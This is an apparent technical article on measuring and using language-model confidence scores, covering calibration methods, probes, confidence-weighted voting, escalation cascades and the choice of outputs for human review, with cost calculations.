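Stated scores lose some information because models use few different numbers. On one set of film reviews, Qwen3-32B gave only eight distinct scores, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. A pipeline has to accept or reject all labels with the same score together, which limits the thresholds it can choose. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that rejecting the least confident 23.6% of labels left the rest 97.9% accurate, but getting above 98% required rejecting 39.7%.

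Their solution uses the probabilities of the digits in the stated score. When a model writes "95", it also assigns probabilities to the other digits it could have written. The weighted score is:

score = sum over digits d of [10d × P(tens digit is d)] + sum over digits d of [d × P(units digit is d)]

Suppose a model writes "95" as its confidence in each of two answers, with a probability of 100% for the 5 both times. For one answer, the tens digit has a 98% probability of being 9 and a 2% probability of being 8, so the score is 89.8 + 5 = 94.8. For the other, the probabilities are 70% for 9, 20% for 8 and 10% for 6, so the score is 85 + 5 = 90. The formula is approximate, because the model's probabilities for the units digit depend on the tens digit it has already written.

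The model has already calculated these probabilities, so weighting the digits adds nothing to the inference cost of asking for a score. On the film reviews, weighting increased the number of distinct scores from 8 to 630, and the pipeline could exceed 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of labels instead of 39.7%. Across four classification tasks, however, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE hardly changed. The main benefit is a finer choice of threshold. The method needs token probabilities, which OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Amazon's services do not return, according to Merdjanovska and colleagues.

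Text-only alternatives cost more. In these tasks the plain reply is only a label, so adding even one stated score raised the cost by 70%. Asking for the two most likely labels, each with a score, cost 2.3 times as much as the plain label and had the highest AUROC, at 0.689. Averaging the stated scores of four samples cost 6.8 times as much and had an AUROC of 0.678. Measuring agreement among four samples cost four times as much and had the lowest AUROC, though on another measure it came first or last depending on how the researchers drew the curve.

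Token probability has the opposite weakness. It takes many values, but it can understate confidence when several strings express the same answer. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by adding the probabilities of tokens with similar meanings, such as "TV" and "television". It also includes tokens that match the start of the text the model generated, so "tele" counts towards "television". The clusters of similar tokens come from the model's vocabulary and need calculating only once.

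The clustering method raised the average AUROC of token probability across six open models by 0.016 to 0.041 on three sets of factual questions. The highest average was 0.889, on trivia. The scoring can run without a graphics processor, and it added 98% less overhead than an earlier method that used a separate model to compare meanings. It needs the full token probabilities and the model's token embeddings, so it suits open models. Cao and colleagues tested only factual questions. On invoices, the clustering could do harm if it grouped different numbers together.

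### Probes on internal states

A team with full access to a model can train a probe to read the model's activations as it generates text. The probe built by Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues has about 25 million parameters and adds less than 3% to response time. It identifies the separate claims in an answer and gives each an uncertainty score. In the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", for example, it gives the nationality a low score and the year, which should be 1903, a high one.

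Most of the computation happens before deployment. The researchers drew 20 samples for each of about 17,500 training prompts, or about 350,000 in total. Another model judged whether each sample supported or contradicted each claim in the main answer. Each claim's training label was the share of samples that contradicted it, among those that addressed it. The probe learns to predict this share without drawing the samples.

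The AUROC of 0.94 overstates how well the probe performs, because the test labels came from the same procedure as the training labels. A comparison with human judgements is more useful. Five annotators checked 2,000 claims and found that 18.6% were wrong. The table shows the results of rejecting the fifth of the claims that each signal rated least certain.

| Signal | Error rate among accepted claims | Share of all errors in the rejected fifth |
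|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 10.5% | 55% |
| Token entropy | 15.2% | 35% |
| Contradictions among ten samples | 16.1% | 31% |
| Stated confidence | 16.4% | 29% |
| P(True) | 16.8% | 28% |
| Random choice | 18.6% | 20% |

The probe found nearly twice as many errors as stated confidence did, but some of its advantage comes from scoring each claim separately. Stated confidence, P(True) and the ten-sample check each gave one score to the whole answer. The gap could be smaller on short answers with only one claim. P(True) was also hard to use because the model chose "true" 93.8% of the time.

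The probe learns from disagreement between samples, so an error that the model repeats in every sample gets a training label of zero uncertainty. The probe therefore misses the same kind of error as the agreement score. Each model also needs its own probe, so a team that changes models has to pay for training again.

Simpler probes can estimate how often a model would answer a question correctly over many attempts. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates with actual success rates on 500 mathematics problems. For three open models, the probe's mean squared error was between 0.022 and 0.047. Using one graded attempt as the estimate, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, gave errors of 0.024 to 0.054. The probe was therefore about as informative as one graded attempt.

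However, you can't tell from a success rate which attempts went wrong. Yang and colleagues prove that the Brier score on individual answers equals the Brier score against success rates plus the variance in correctness between attempts. If a model reads an invoice correctly on 80% of runs, even a perfect estimate of that rate has a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on the individual answers. To do better, a signal has to use information about the particular answer.

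### Checking one claim at a time

Pipelines with access only to text can also score claims separately, but at a much higher cost per response. In the method of Abbasli and colleagues, a small model first splits the answer into self-contained claims of up to 15 words. A verifier then scores each claim. The method can combine this score with the share of other sampled answers that contain the same claim. Finally, it rescales the scores using labelled data. A pipeline can then accept most of an answer and look up evidence only for the doubtful claims.

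Abbasli and colleagues estimate cost by counting calls, assuming about four claims per answer.

| Method | Calls | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt or stated confidence | 1 | 1 |
| HalluMeasure, an earlier claim-level method | 1, plus a check for each claim | About 5 |
| Abbasli and colleagues' method | 1, plus 1 to extract claims and a check for each | About 6 |
| Cross-examination by another model | 5 rounds of 2 | About 10 |

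Counting calls can overstate the cost, because the checks produce short replies. Suppose the plain call has the same lengths as in the invoice example and costs 2,500 units. Extracting four claims might take 400 input tokens and 100 output tokens, which cost 900 units. If each check sends the 1,000-token document with 80 tokens for the claim and instructions, and receives a ten-token reply, it costs 1,130 units. With four checks, the total is 7,920 units, or about 3.2 times the cost of the plain call. Checks that reason at length or search the web would cost far more.

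However, the count also leaves out the extra samples needed to see how often a claim recurs, and the method's best result depended on them. On trivia questions answered by GPT-4o, the method had an ECE of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for rescaled token probability. The tuned weights put everything on recurrence across samples and nothing on the verifier, so the claim checks in the cost table contributed nothing to that score. The method's AUROC was 0.623, compared with 0.765 for token probability, so the cheaper signal was better at finding wrong answers.

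The method failed on questions built around common misconceptions, where GPT-4o's ECE was 0.412 with claim-level scores and 0.118 with rescaled token probability. The model generated the misconceptions fluently and then gave them high scores. Cross-examination, in which another model checks for contradictions, reduced the ECE to 0.112, but its AUROC was still below 0.5.

Splitting answers into claims also introduces errors. Abbasli and colleagues manually checked 50 examples and found extraction errors in roughly 8–12% of claims. For reasoning models, they recommend extracting claims only from the final answer, because the intermediate steps produce many poorly calibrated scores. The method is most worth using when a long answer mixes right and wrong statements and someone will act on the individual scores. An invoice pipeline already has separate fields, so it can get a score for each one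 without the extraction step.

### Votes weighted by confidence

If a pipeline already takes several samples and a majority vote, confidence scores can improve the answers themselves. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, give each sample a vote that grows with its confidence c:

weight of a sample = exp(c ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(c ÷ T) over all samples

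The answer with the largest total weight wins. The temperature T controls how much confidence counts. At a very high T all votes count equally, and at a very low T the answer from the single most confident sample wins.

Suppose the correct amount is 1,200.00. Two of five runs return it with a confidence of 0.9, and the other three return 1,500.00 with a confidence of 0.6. A plain majority vote picks 1,500.00. Confidence weighting gives the two correct votes 64% of the total weight when T is 0.3, so they win, but only 47% when T is 1, so they lose. A team therefore needs some labelled answers to choose T. Taubenfeld and colleagues used 10% of their data for this.

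The tests covered nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. The table below shows how many samples an ordinary majority vote needed to match a weighted vote with ten samples. The accuracy gain is the weighted vote's improvement over the ordinary vote when both use ten samples, as a percentage of the ordinary vote's accuracy.

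| Signal used as the weight | Ordinary samples needed to match ten weighted ones | Relative gain in accuracy | Right answer scores higher, same question | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 11.1 | 0.2% | 52.2% | 0.005 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 14.4 | 0.4% | 56.1% | 0.046 |
| Token probability of the whole response | 14.6 | 0.8% | 59.0% | 0.090 |
| P(True) | 18.6 | 1.1% | 62.3% | 0.030 |

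The saving in samples looks much larger than the gain in accuracy because an ordinary vote improves slowly after the first few samples. A pipeline that takes ten samples could use P(True) to get the same accuracy at lower cost, but it probably wouldn't produce many more right answers.

The best-calibrated signal was the least useful for voting. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If its stated confidence is 95% for every answer to an easy question and 5% for every answer to a hard one, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but every sample of the same question gets the same weight, so the scores can't change the vote. For voting, it matters how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong answer to the same question. Ranking the four signals by this measure gives the same order as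 ranking them by savings.

This also explains why P(True) can do well here and badly in Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues' test. If T is low enough, a vote uses small differences between scores even when all the scores are close to 1. Still, 62.3% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Taubenfeld and colleagues treat the cost of confidence scores as negligible, because each score takes only about 20 extra input tokens and one output token. This is true for a team that runs its own model and keeps the processed text in memory, but a team that uses an API has to pay for the earlier text again. In the invoice example, a P(True) call adds about 10% to the cost of each sample with caching and 55% without. The 46% saving at ten samples then falls to 41% with caching and 17% without. If stated confidence also used separate calls without caching, ten weighted samples would cost more than the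 14.4 ordinary ones they replace. Putting the score in the original reply avoids most of this cost.

Other methods use confidence before the samples are complete. *Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency* (Sultan and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) generates solutions in parallel and periodically drops some of them, based on the model's confidence and on how much their wording overlaps. This used 10–35% fewer tokens in many tests on three sets of mathematics problems. *CER* (2025) weights each vote by confidence in the important intermediate steps and reports accuracy gains of up to 7.4% in mathematics, but it needs more processing than a single score.

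### Training a model to give better scores

Training is a one-time cost rather than a cost on every call. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions with known answers. Training used one answer per question, without repeated sampling, and took four minutes on four GPUs. Afterwards, asking a model for a confidence score cost the same as before.

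For every possible score from 0 to 100, the training calculates the squared difference from the outcome, as in the Brier score. The loss is the average of these squared differences, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each score. If an answer is wrong and the model gives a 70% probability to writing "90" and 30% to writing "50", the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642. Shifting all the probability to "10" would reduce it to 0.01. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model always writes the available score closest to its true chance of being right.

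| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

These are averages over five sets of questions, only one of which matched the training data. The AUROC gains are similar to those Del and colleagues got from a second sample, though the models started lower. The results were uneven, and Ministral's AUROC on one set of reasoning questions stayed close to 0.51.

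Users of closed models can't train them this way, but they can train a small open model to score the closed model's answers. Li and colleagues did this for GPT-4o with the Llama model. ECE fell from 0.164 to 0.097, and average AUROC rose from 0.595 to 0.628. About three-quarters of the AUROC gain came from one of the five question sets, where AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.649. It rose by less than 0.02 on the other four. Otherwise, the small scorer mainly improved calibration, which simple rescaling can also do.

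Reinforcement learning is a more expensive option that can also change how the model reasons. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the model's stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2qp − p². This is highest when p equals q, so overstating confidence lowers the expected reward.

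After training, ECE on factual questions fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy changed little, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A constant confidence equal to the new accuracy would have scored 0.230, so the trained confidence scores also helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

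This kind of training is harder because models start with nearly all their confidence scores in a narrow, high range. Reinforcement learning can reward only the scores a model produces, so a model that almost never states 30% has little chance to learn when 30% is right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proposes an earlier training stage, called CalibSFT, that teaches the model to use the whole range. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each training question and gave each answer a target score halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40 of the 50 answers were right, the right ones got a target of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.4. The model learned scores from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones.

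Used alone, CalibSFT had mixed results on Qwen3-8B. On mathematics, which matched the training data, ECE fell from 0.344 to 0.142 and AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.799. On other kinds of questions, ECE fell from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612. The scores on those questions were better calibrated but less useful for finding errors. A team that trains on one type of document should therefore check AUROC on other types before relying on the new scores.

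Adding reinforcement learning solved this problem. With the same reward that Guo and colleagues used, AUROC on the other questions reached 0.694 without CalibSFT and 0.713 with it. CalibSFT had a larger effect on calibration, reducing ECE from 0.312 to 0.182. It also improved AUROC and ECE with four other reinforcement-learning methods, without lowering average accuracy.

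## Spending more computation only on uncertain items

Sampling a second answer for every item doubles the bill, even though most first answers may already be right. A pipeline can instead get a cheap first answer with a score, accept the answer if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise run a more expensive step. That step can be longer reasoning, more samples, a stronger model or a human reviewer, though a reviewer's cost is very different. Passing an item to the next step is called escalation, and a chain of increasingly expensive models is called a cascade.

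### When escalation is cheaper

Let c1 be the cost of the first answer, s the cost of its score, c2 the cost of the costlier step, and p the share of items escalated. Every item costs c1 + s, and the escalated share costs c2 on top:

average cost = c1 + s + p·c2

Sending every item straight to the costlier step costs c2 per item, so escalation is cheaper only if:

p < 1 − (c1 + s) ÷ c2

In the invoice example, the first answer costs 2,500 units and a confidence field costs 115. The table assumes that a stronger model uses the same number of tokens as the weaker one. The price ratio of 4 compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6.2 Sol, and the ratio of 40 compares Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Haiku 5.5.

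| Costlier step and source of the score | c1 + s | c2 | Cheaper if p is below | Cost at p = 30%, relative to sending everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model with 3,000 reasoning tokens, confidence field | 2,615 | 17,500 | 85% | 45% |
| Model at 4 times the price, confidence field | 2,615 | 10,000 | 74% | 56% |
| Model at 40 times the price, confidence field | 2,615 | 100,000 | 97% | 33% |
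| Model at 4 times the price, agreement of two samples | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 80% |
| Model at 4 times the price, agreement of ten samples | 25,000 | 10,000 | Never | 280% |

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) encountered the problem in the last row in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*. They took ten samples per question from a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters and escalated 56% of the arithmetic questions to a model with 12 billion. If computation is proportional to model size, this used 16.7 units per question, compared with 12 for always calling the larger model. With five samples and 40% of questions escalated, it used 9.8 units, and accuracy was 50.8%, compared with 48.4% for the larger model alone.

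The comparison changes if the costlier step adds samples to a majority vote, because the first answer still counts as a vote. Taking all the samples for every item costs c1 + c2, so escalating only uncertain items saves money whenever s is less than (1 − p)·c2. If 30% of invoices get four extra samples, the average cost is 5,615 units per invoice, compared with 12,500 if every invoice gets five samples.

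Escalated items also take longer. At the speeds assumed earlier, an invoice that needs reasoning would take about 38 seconds instead of 34.

### How confident errors limit accuracy

An error that scores above the threshold never reaches the costlier step. If a is the accuracy of the first answers and m the share of their errors that score above the threshold, then:

highest possible accuracy = 1 − m(1 − a)

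Suppose the cheap model gets 900 of 1,000 invoices right, a model at four times the price would get 970 right, and the pipeline sends the 200 invoices with the lowest confidence scores to the stronger model. If those 200 include 60 of the cheap model's 100 errors, the other 40 remain uncorrected, so accuracy can't exceed 96%. If the stronger model gets 180 of the 200 right, the final accuracy is 94%, at 46% of the cost of sending it every invoice. Sending it 200 invoices at random would give 91.4% on average.

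Real confidence scores can set a much lower limit on how much a second step helps. In Sánchez's test with the full document folder, a 60% confidence threshold would have flagged only 5 of Claude Fable 5's 23 errors, so even a perfect second step could have raised accuracy only from 77.9% to 82.7%.

### Longer reasoning for low scores

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, tested escalation within a single model. Each of three open models answered questions from seven datasets directly, then answered again with reasoning if its confidence was low. The researchers measured confidence with four signals: stated confidence, P(True), perplexity (a measure based on token probability) and margin (the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options). They used 10% of the questions to choose the threshold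 that needed the least computation while keeping accuracy within one point of always reasoning, then tested it on the rest.

| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, always reasoning | Best signal | Share of questions escalated | Reasoning tokens saved | Saved with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.1% | 79.9% | Margin | 68% | 13% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.8% | 83.8% | P(True) | 74% | 19% | 0.4% |
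| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 79.1% | P(True) | 91% | 7% | 0.0% |

Stated confidence saved almost no computation, because preserving accuracy meant escalating about 99% of questions or more. Even the best signals saved fewer tokens than their escalation rates suggest. GPT-OSS-20B skipped reasoning on 32% of questions but saved only 13% of the tokens, probably because the skipped questions were easier and needed less reasoning. A team should therefore estimate c2 from escalated items, not from all items.

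With a perfect signal, only 32–46% of questions would have gone through reasoning, and accuracy would have been 4–5 points higher than with reasoning on every question, because reasoning sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. In practice, 27–51% of all questions went through reasoning even though the direct answer was already right. Only about 1% kept a wrong direct answer that reasoning would have corrected, as the one-point tolerance was meant to ensure.

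The savings also depended on the task. On some commonsense and general-knowledge questions, the two larger models could use 30–50% fewer tokens and still be as accurate as when they always reasoned. On GSM8K, direct answers were wrong so often that few tokens could be saved.

### A stronger model for low scores

*Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference* (Chen, Chen and Yen, 2026) tests a system that passes uncertain questions from smaller models to larger ones. The system kept a smaller model's answer only if a trained probe predicted that the model could answer correctly and the model gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.9. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters backed by one with 70 billion scored 83.2%, against 83.6% for the larger model alone. The pair used 36% less computation and 33% less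 time. Starting with a 3-billion-parameter model and passing uncertain questions through both larger ones saved 44% of the computation but lowered accuracy to 81.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the smallest model was overconfident, so the system kept some of its answers when it should have sent the questions to a larger model.

The method saved much less on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The probe assigned only 21 of the 448 questions to the 8B model, and the reported saving was 3.9%. That figure seems to exclude the computation needed to run the probe on the other questions. If every question needed a full pass through the 8B model, the cascade would have used about 7% more computation than the 70B model alone.

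Training can give the smaller model a better confidence score. *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, 2024) describes Self-REF, a method in which a small model first answers the training questions. The researchers add a "confident" token after each right answer and an "unconfident" token after each wrong one, then fine-tune the model on the results. They exclude the text of the wrong answers from the training signal so that the model learns to flag wrong answers but not to repeat them. The score is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the combined probability of both tokens, so it adds only one token to the reply.

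The table shows the share of questions that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to escalate to match the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter version.

| Dataset | Self-REF | Token probability after ordinary fine-tuning | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 39% | 90% | 100% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 49% | 70% | 75% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 65% | 70% | 92% |
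| MedQA (medical exams) | 40% | 80% | 100% |

Comparing Self-REF with stated confidence overstates Self-REF's advantage, because fine-tuning also taught the small model the task, while the 70B model had no such training. The middle column is a fairer comparison, and it also shows that better calibration doesn't guarantee better escalation. On MMLU, token probability after fine-tuning had a better Brier score than Self-REF (0.206 against 0.320), yet it needed more than twice as many escalations. Self-REF also worked worse on unfamiliar questions. After training on OpenbookQA, the model had to escalate about 70% of MMLU questions instead of 39%.

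A cascade should also beat the best single model that costs the same. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) compared the two using eight models, five benchmarks and nine scores based on token probabilities or trained classifiers. Two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model within the same budget. Allowing three or more models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points, so a team can reasonably stop at two.

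### More samples when both candidates fail

Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, used a verifier trained from Qwen3-8B to decide when to draw more samples. The verifier reads two candidate solutions and rates each from 0 to 10. If it rates both as wrong, the system generates more candidates until one passes or it reaches a limit. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the system reached 77% accuracy with solutions from Qwen3-32B, using 75% of the tokens that a majority vote used.

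Unlike an agreement score, the verifier can reject two identical wrong answers. It needed training to do this, because the original model rated nearly every solution highly. The baseline was a vote over a fixed number of samples, so some of the saving in computation may come from stopping early. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so small differences in accuracy are unreliable.

### When chance or a simple rule does as well

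A score can predict the cheap model's errors well and still be a poor guide to escalation, because the stronger model may fail on the same items. Bouchard derives a formula for the accuracy gained over escalating the same number of items at random, averaged over all escalation rates. For two models with accuracies a1 and a2:

average gain = a1(1 − a1)(AUROC1 − ½) − a2(1 − a2)(AUROC2 − ½)

AUROC1 measures how well the cheap model's score separates that model's right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC2 measures how well the same score separates the stronger model's right and wrong answers. Suppose the cheap model is right 60% of the time, the stronger model is right 70% of the time, and AUROC1 is 0.8. If the score carries no information about the stronger model's answers, AUROC2 is 0.5 and the gain over random escalation averages 7.2 points. If the score predicts both models' errors equally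 well, AUROC2 is also 0.8 and the average gain is 0.9 points. In Bouchard's simulations, the gain fell from 3.2–5.7 points to between −1.8 and 2.0 points as the scores came to reflect difficulty shared by all the models, even though AUROC1 stayed at 0.9.

Random escalation was also competitive in some of Lewis-Lim and colleagues' tests. No signal consistently beat it across escalation rates with Qwen3-8B, and stated confidence and P(True) often did worse than random escalation with GPT-OSS-20B.

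Pishehvar and colleagues compared their signal, disagreement among ten samples, with a rule based only on the question. On artificial arithmetic problems, disagreement predicted the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations gave 0.84 and 0.83 without calling a model. A similar rule for invoices might send every handwritten one to the stronger model. On GSM8K, however, disagreement reached 0.87, while the number of steps in the reference solution gave 0.65. Using disagreement to choose which 56% of those problems to escalate gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 43.5% when they were chosen at random.

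Escalation can't help if the more expensive step also lacks the answer. In a small trial by Pishehvar and colleagues on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and things, both models were wrong on 72% of questions. Looking up the facts would have been a better use of the money. Escalating more items can also lower accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* describes a 2026 test of a cascade that started with its strongest judge. For one type of error, passing any of the uncertain items to the next judge made the results worse.

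### Why the pipeline should apply the threshold

A prompt could tell the model to answer only if it is, say, at least 75% sure, and the pipeline could escalate whatever the model declines. However, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that small open models don't follow such thresholds. The main tests used short factual questions and covered 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated a threshold and offered credit for abstaining in proportion to that threshold.

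Telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 points with that instruction and by 5.5 points without it. Even when the prompt supplied the probability that an answer was right, the threshold had little effect on whether the models abstained. A pipeline that escalated 91% of its items would lose money on every cascade in the cost table except the one with a fortyfold price difference.

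Larger models may adjust more to the threshold. Moon cites a study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, they would still have scored better by abstaining on every question.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *I-CALM* that GPT-5 mini responded to the wrong part of a scoring rule. The prompt set the score at 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected score only above 70% confidence. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 100 points raised that threshold to 99.4%, but the model withheld about the same share of its wrong answers (47% compared with 48%). When the reward for abstaining rose to 40 points, abstaining always scored higher than answering, but the model still gave 68% of its correct answers.

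Applying the threshold in code lets the team control p. When Moon used labelled answers to rescale P(True) and accepted only answers above the threshold, the share accepted fell from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The labelled answers have to come from questions similar to the ones being screened. A rescaling fitted on ordinary trivia and applied to PopQA accepted 29% of answers at a threshold of 75% and scored worse than accepting none.

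An external threshold on stated confidence gives control over how many answers are accepted, but does not necessarily select better ones. Zong and colleagues compared such a threshold with their full prompt, which also asked for confidence and stressed honesty, at the same number of accepted answers. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lower with the threshold than with the prompt for GPT-5 mini (32.3% against 35.5%), slightly higher for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (33.0% against 32.2%) and clearly higher for Llama 3 8B (57.1% against 51.5%).

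A pipeline can keep p steady on live traffic by resetting the threshold after each item to a chosen percentile of the scores so far. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tried this and got results close to those they got when all the scores were known in advance, though two of the signals became less stable on the Qwen3 models.

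## Choosing which outputs human reviewers see

Human review is usually limited by the reviewers' time. A team that can check 2,000 outputs a week, for example, has to decide which 2,000 to check. Confidence scores can help it choose, but the benefit depends on how well the scores rank the outputs, what the reviewers see and how carefully they check it.

### A fixed number of reviews

Suppose a pipeline produces 10,000 outputs, 1,000 of them are wrong, and reviewers have time to check 2,000. Assume for now that they correct every error in the outputs they check. If they pick outputs at random, they find about 200 errors, and about 10% of the 8,000 unreviewed outputs are still wrong.

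Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 outputs contain errors, and that half of those errors are in the 2,000 outputs with the lowest confidence scores. If reviewers check those 2,000 and correct the errors, 500 errors remain among the 8,000 unreviewed outputs, a rate of 6.25%. The error rate across all 10,000 outputs is then 5%, compared with 8% if reviewers check 2,000 outputs at random. Finding 500 errors at random would take 5,000 reviews, so using the scores saves 3,000 reviews.

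A score needs an AUROC of about 0.75 to put half of the errors in the lowest-scoring fifth of outputs. This holds if the scores of right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, which real scores do only roughly. The table gives other values under the same assumption.

| AUROC | Errors among the 2,000 reviewed | Error rate among the other 8,000 | Reviews saved compared with random choice |
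|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 8.8% | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 420 | 7.3% | 2,200 |
| 0.75 | 500 | 6.3% | 3,000 |
| 0.8 | 575 | 5.3% | 3,750 |
| 0.9 | 765 | 2.9% | 5,650 |

Stated confidence usually has an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, so half is a fairly good result for it. Ties can make the result worse. If a model gives 500 outputs a low score and 6,000 outputs exactly 95%, reviewers who can check 2,000 have to pick the other 1,500 at random from the tied group.

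The token cost is small compared with this saving. At the lengths and prices in the invoice example, a confidence field for 10,000 outputs costs $4.60 on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 12 cents on Haiku 5.5. If a review takes one minute and a reviewer costs $30 an hour, 3,000 reviews cost $1,500.

Whether a more expensive signal saves money depends on its cost and on how long a review takes. In the study by Del and colleagues, a second sample raised AUROC on science questions from about 0.74 to 0.80. Under the bell-curve assumption, that would put about 100 more errors in the reviewed fifth. Without the second sample, reviewers could find about 100 more errors by checking about 740 more outputs in order of the original score, which would cost $370. The second sample, with its own confidence score, costs about $105 without reasoning and $705 with 3,000 reasoning tokens. With reasoning, it costs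 less than the extra reviews only if each review takes about two minutes or more.

### Reviewers who miss errors

Reviewers also make mistakes. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, s the share of those errors that reach a reviewer, and h the share of them that the reviewer corrects, then:

residual error = e × (1 − s × h)

The table compares perfect reviewers with reviewers who catch 80% of the errors they see.

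| | Errors corrected | Errors left in reviewed outputs | Errors left in unreviewed outputs | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, all errors caught | 200 | 0 | 800 | 8.0% |
| Lowest scores, all errors caught | 500 | 0 | 500 | 5.0% |
| Random choice, 80% caught | 160 | 40 | 800 | 8.4% |
| Lowest scores, 80% caught | 400 | 100 | 500 | 6.0% |

If reviewers miss a fifth of the errors they see, checking the 2,000 outputs selected using the score corrects 400 errors instead of 500, which leaves 100 more in the final outputs. The score still saves 3,000 reviews, because correcting 400 errors by checking outputs at random would take 5,000. To correct 500 errors, the reviewers would have to check about 3,000 outputs selected using the score.

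Flagging saves fewer checks if reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors in flagged outputs than in random ones, perhaps because the flagged errors are harder to see. If they catch 80% of errors in a random sample but only 60% in the flagged fifth, their 2,000 checks of flagged outputs correct 300 errors, and random review would need 3,750 checks to correct as many. Reviewers can also make correct outputs wrong. If they did this to 2% of the 1,500 correct outputs in the flagged fifth, they would add 30 errors.

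Some errors cost more than others, so the outputs with the lowest confidence may not be the best ones to review. If an error would cost the full amount of an invoice, a $50,000 invoice with 95% confidence has an expected loss of $2,500, while a $100 invoice with 50% confidence has an expected loss of $50. Sorting by expected loss puts the larger invoice first, but it uses the confidence score as a probability, so the scores need to be calibrated as well as ranked correctly.

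### Confidence thresholds in text annotation

A team can accept every output above a confidence threshold and review the rest, instead of reviewing a fixed number. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested whether high-confidence labels are accurate enough to accept without review. In September 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki ran models on 18 classification tasks with 7,977 items in total, including identifying the emotion in a message and rating the empathy in replies to people seeking support.

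The study centres on Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe. A decision model takes a question with a fixed list of answers and returns a choice, a probability for each answer and a confidence score, rather than free text. For comparison, 19 language models answered the same questions and stated their confidence from 0 to 100.

Ibrahim and Zaki preregistered a target for the 15 tasks in the main evaluation. On the median task, labels with at least 90% confidence had to be at least 85% accurate and cover at least 15% of the items. Jev's confident labels covered 37.6% of items but were only 81.5% accurate. On one task, Jev gave no label at least 90% confidence. On 6 of the other 14, its labels above that threshold were at least 85% accurate.

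The model's confident labels were 97.5% accurate on figurative language, 92.2% on features of Indian English and 90.9% on changes in word meaning. They were much less accurate on tasks that involve judging a conversation, at 61.1% for predicting whether a discussion would turn toxic and 64.4% for judging power relations between Wikipedia editors.

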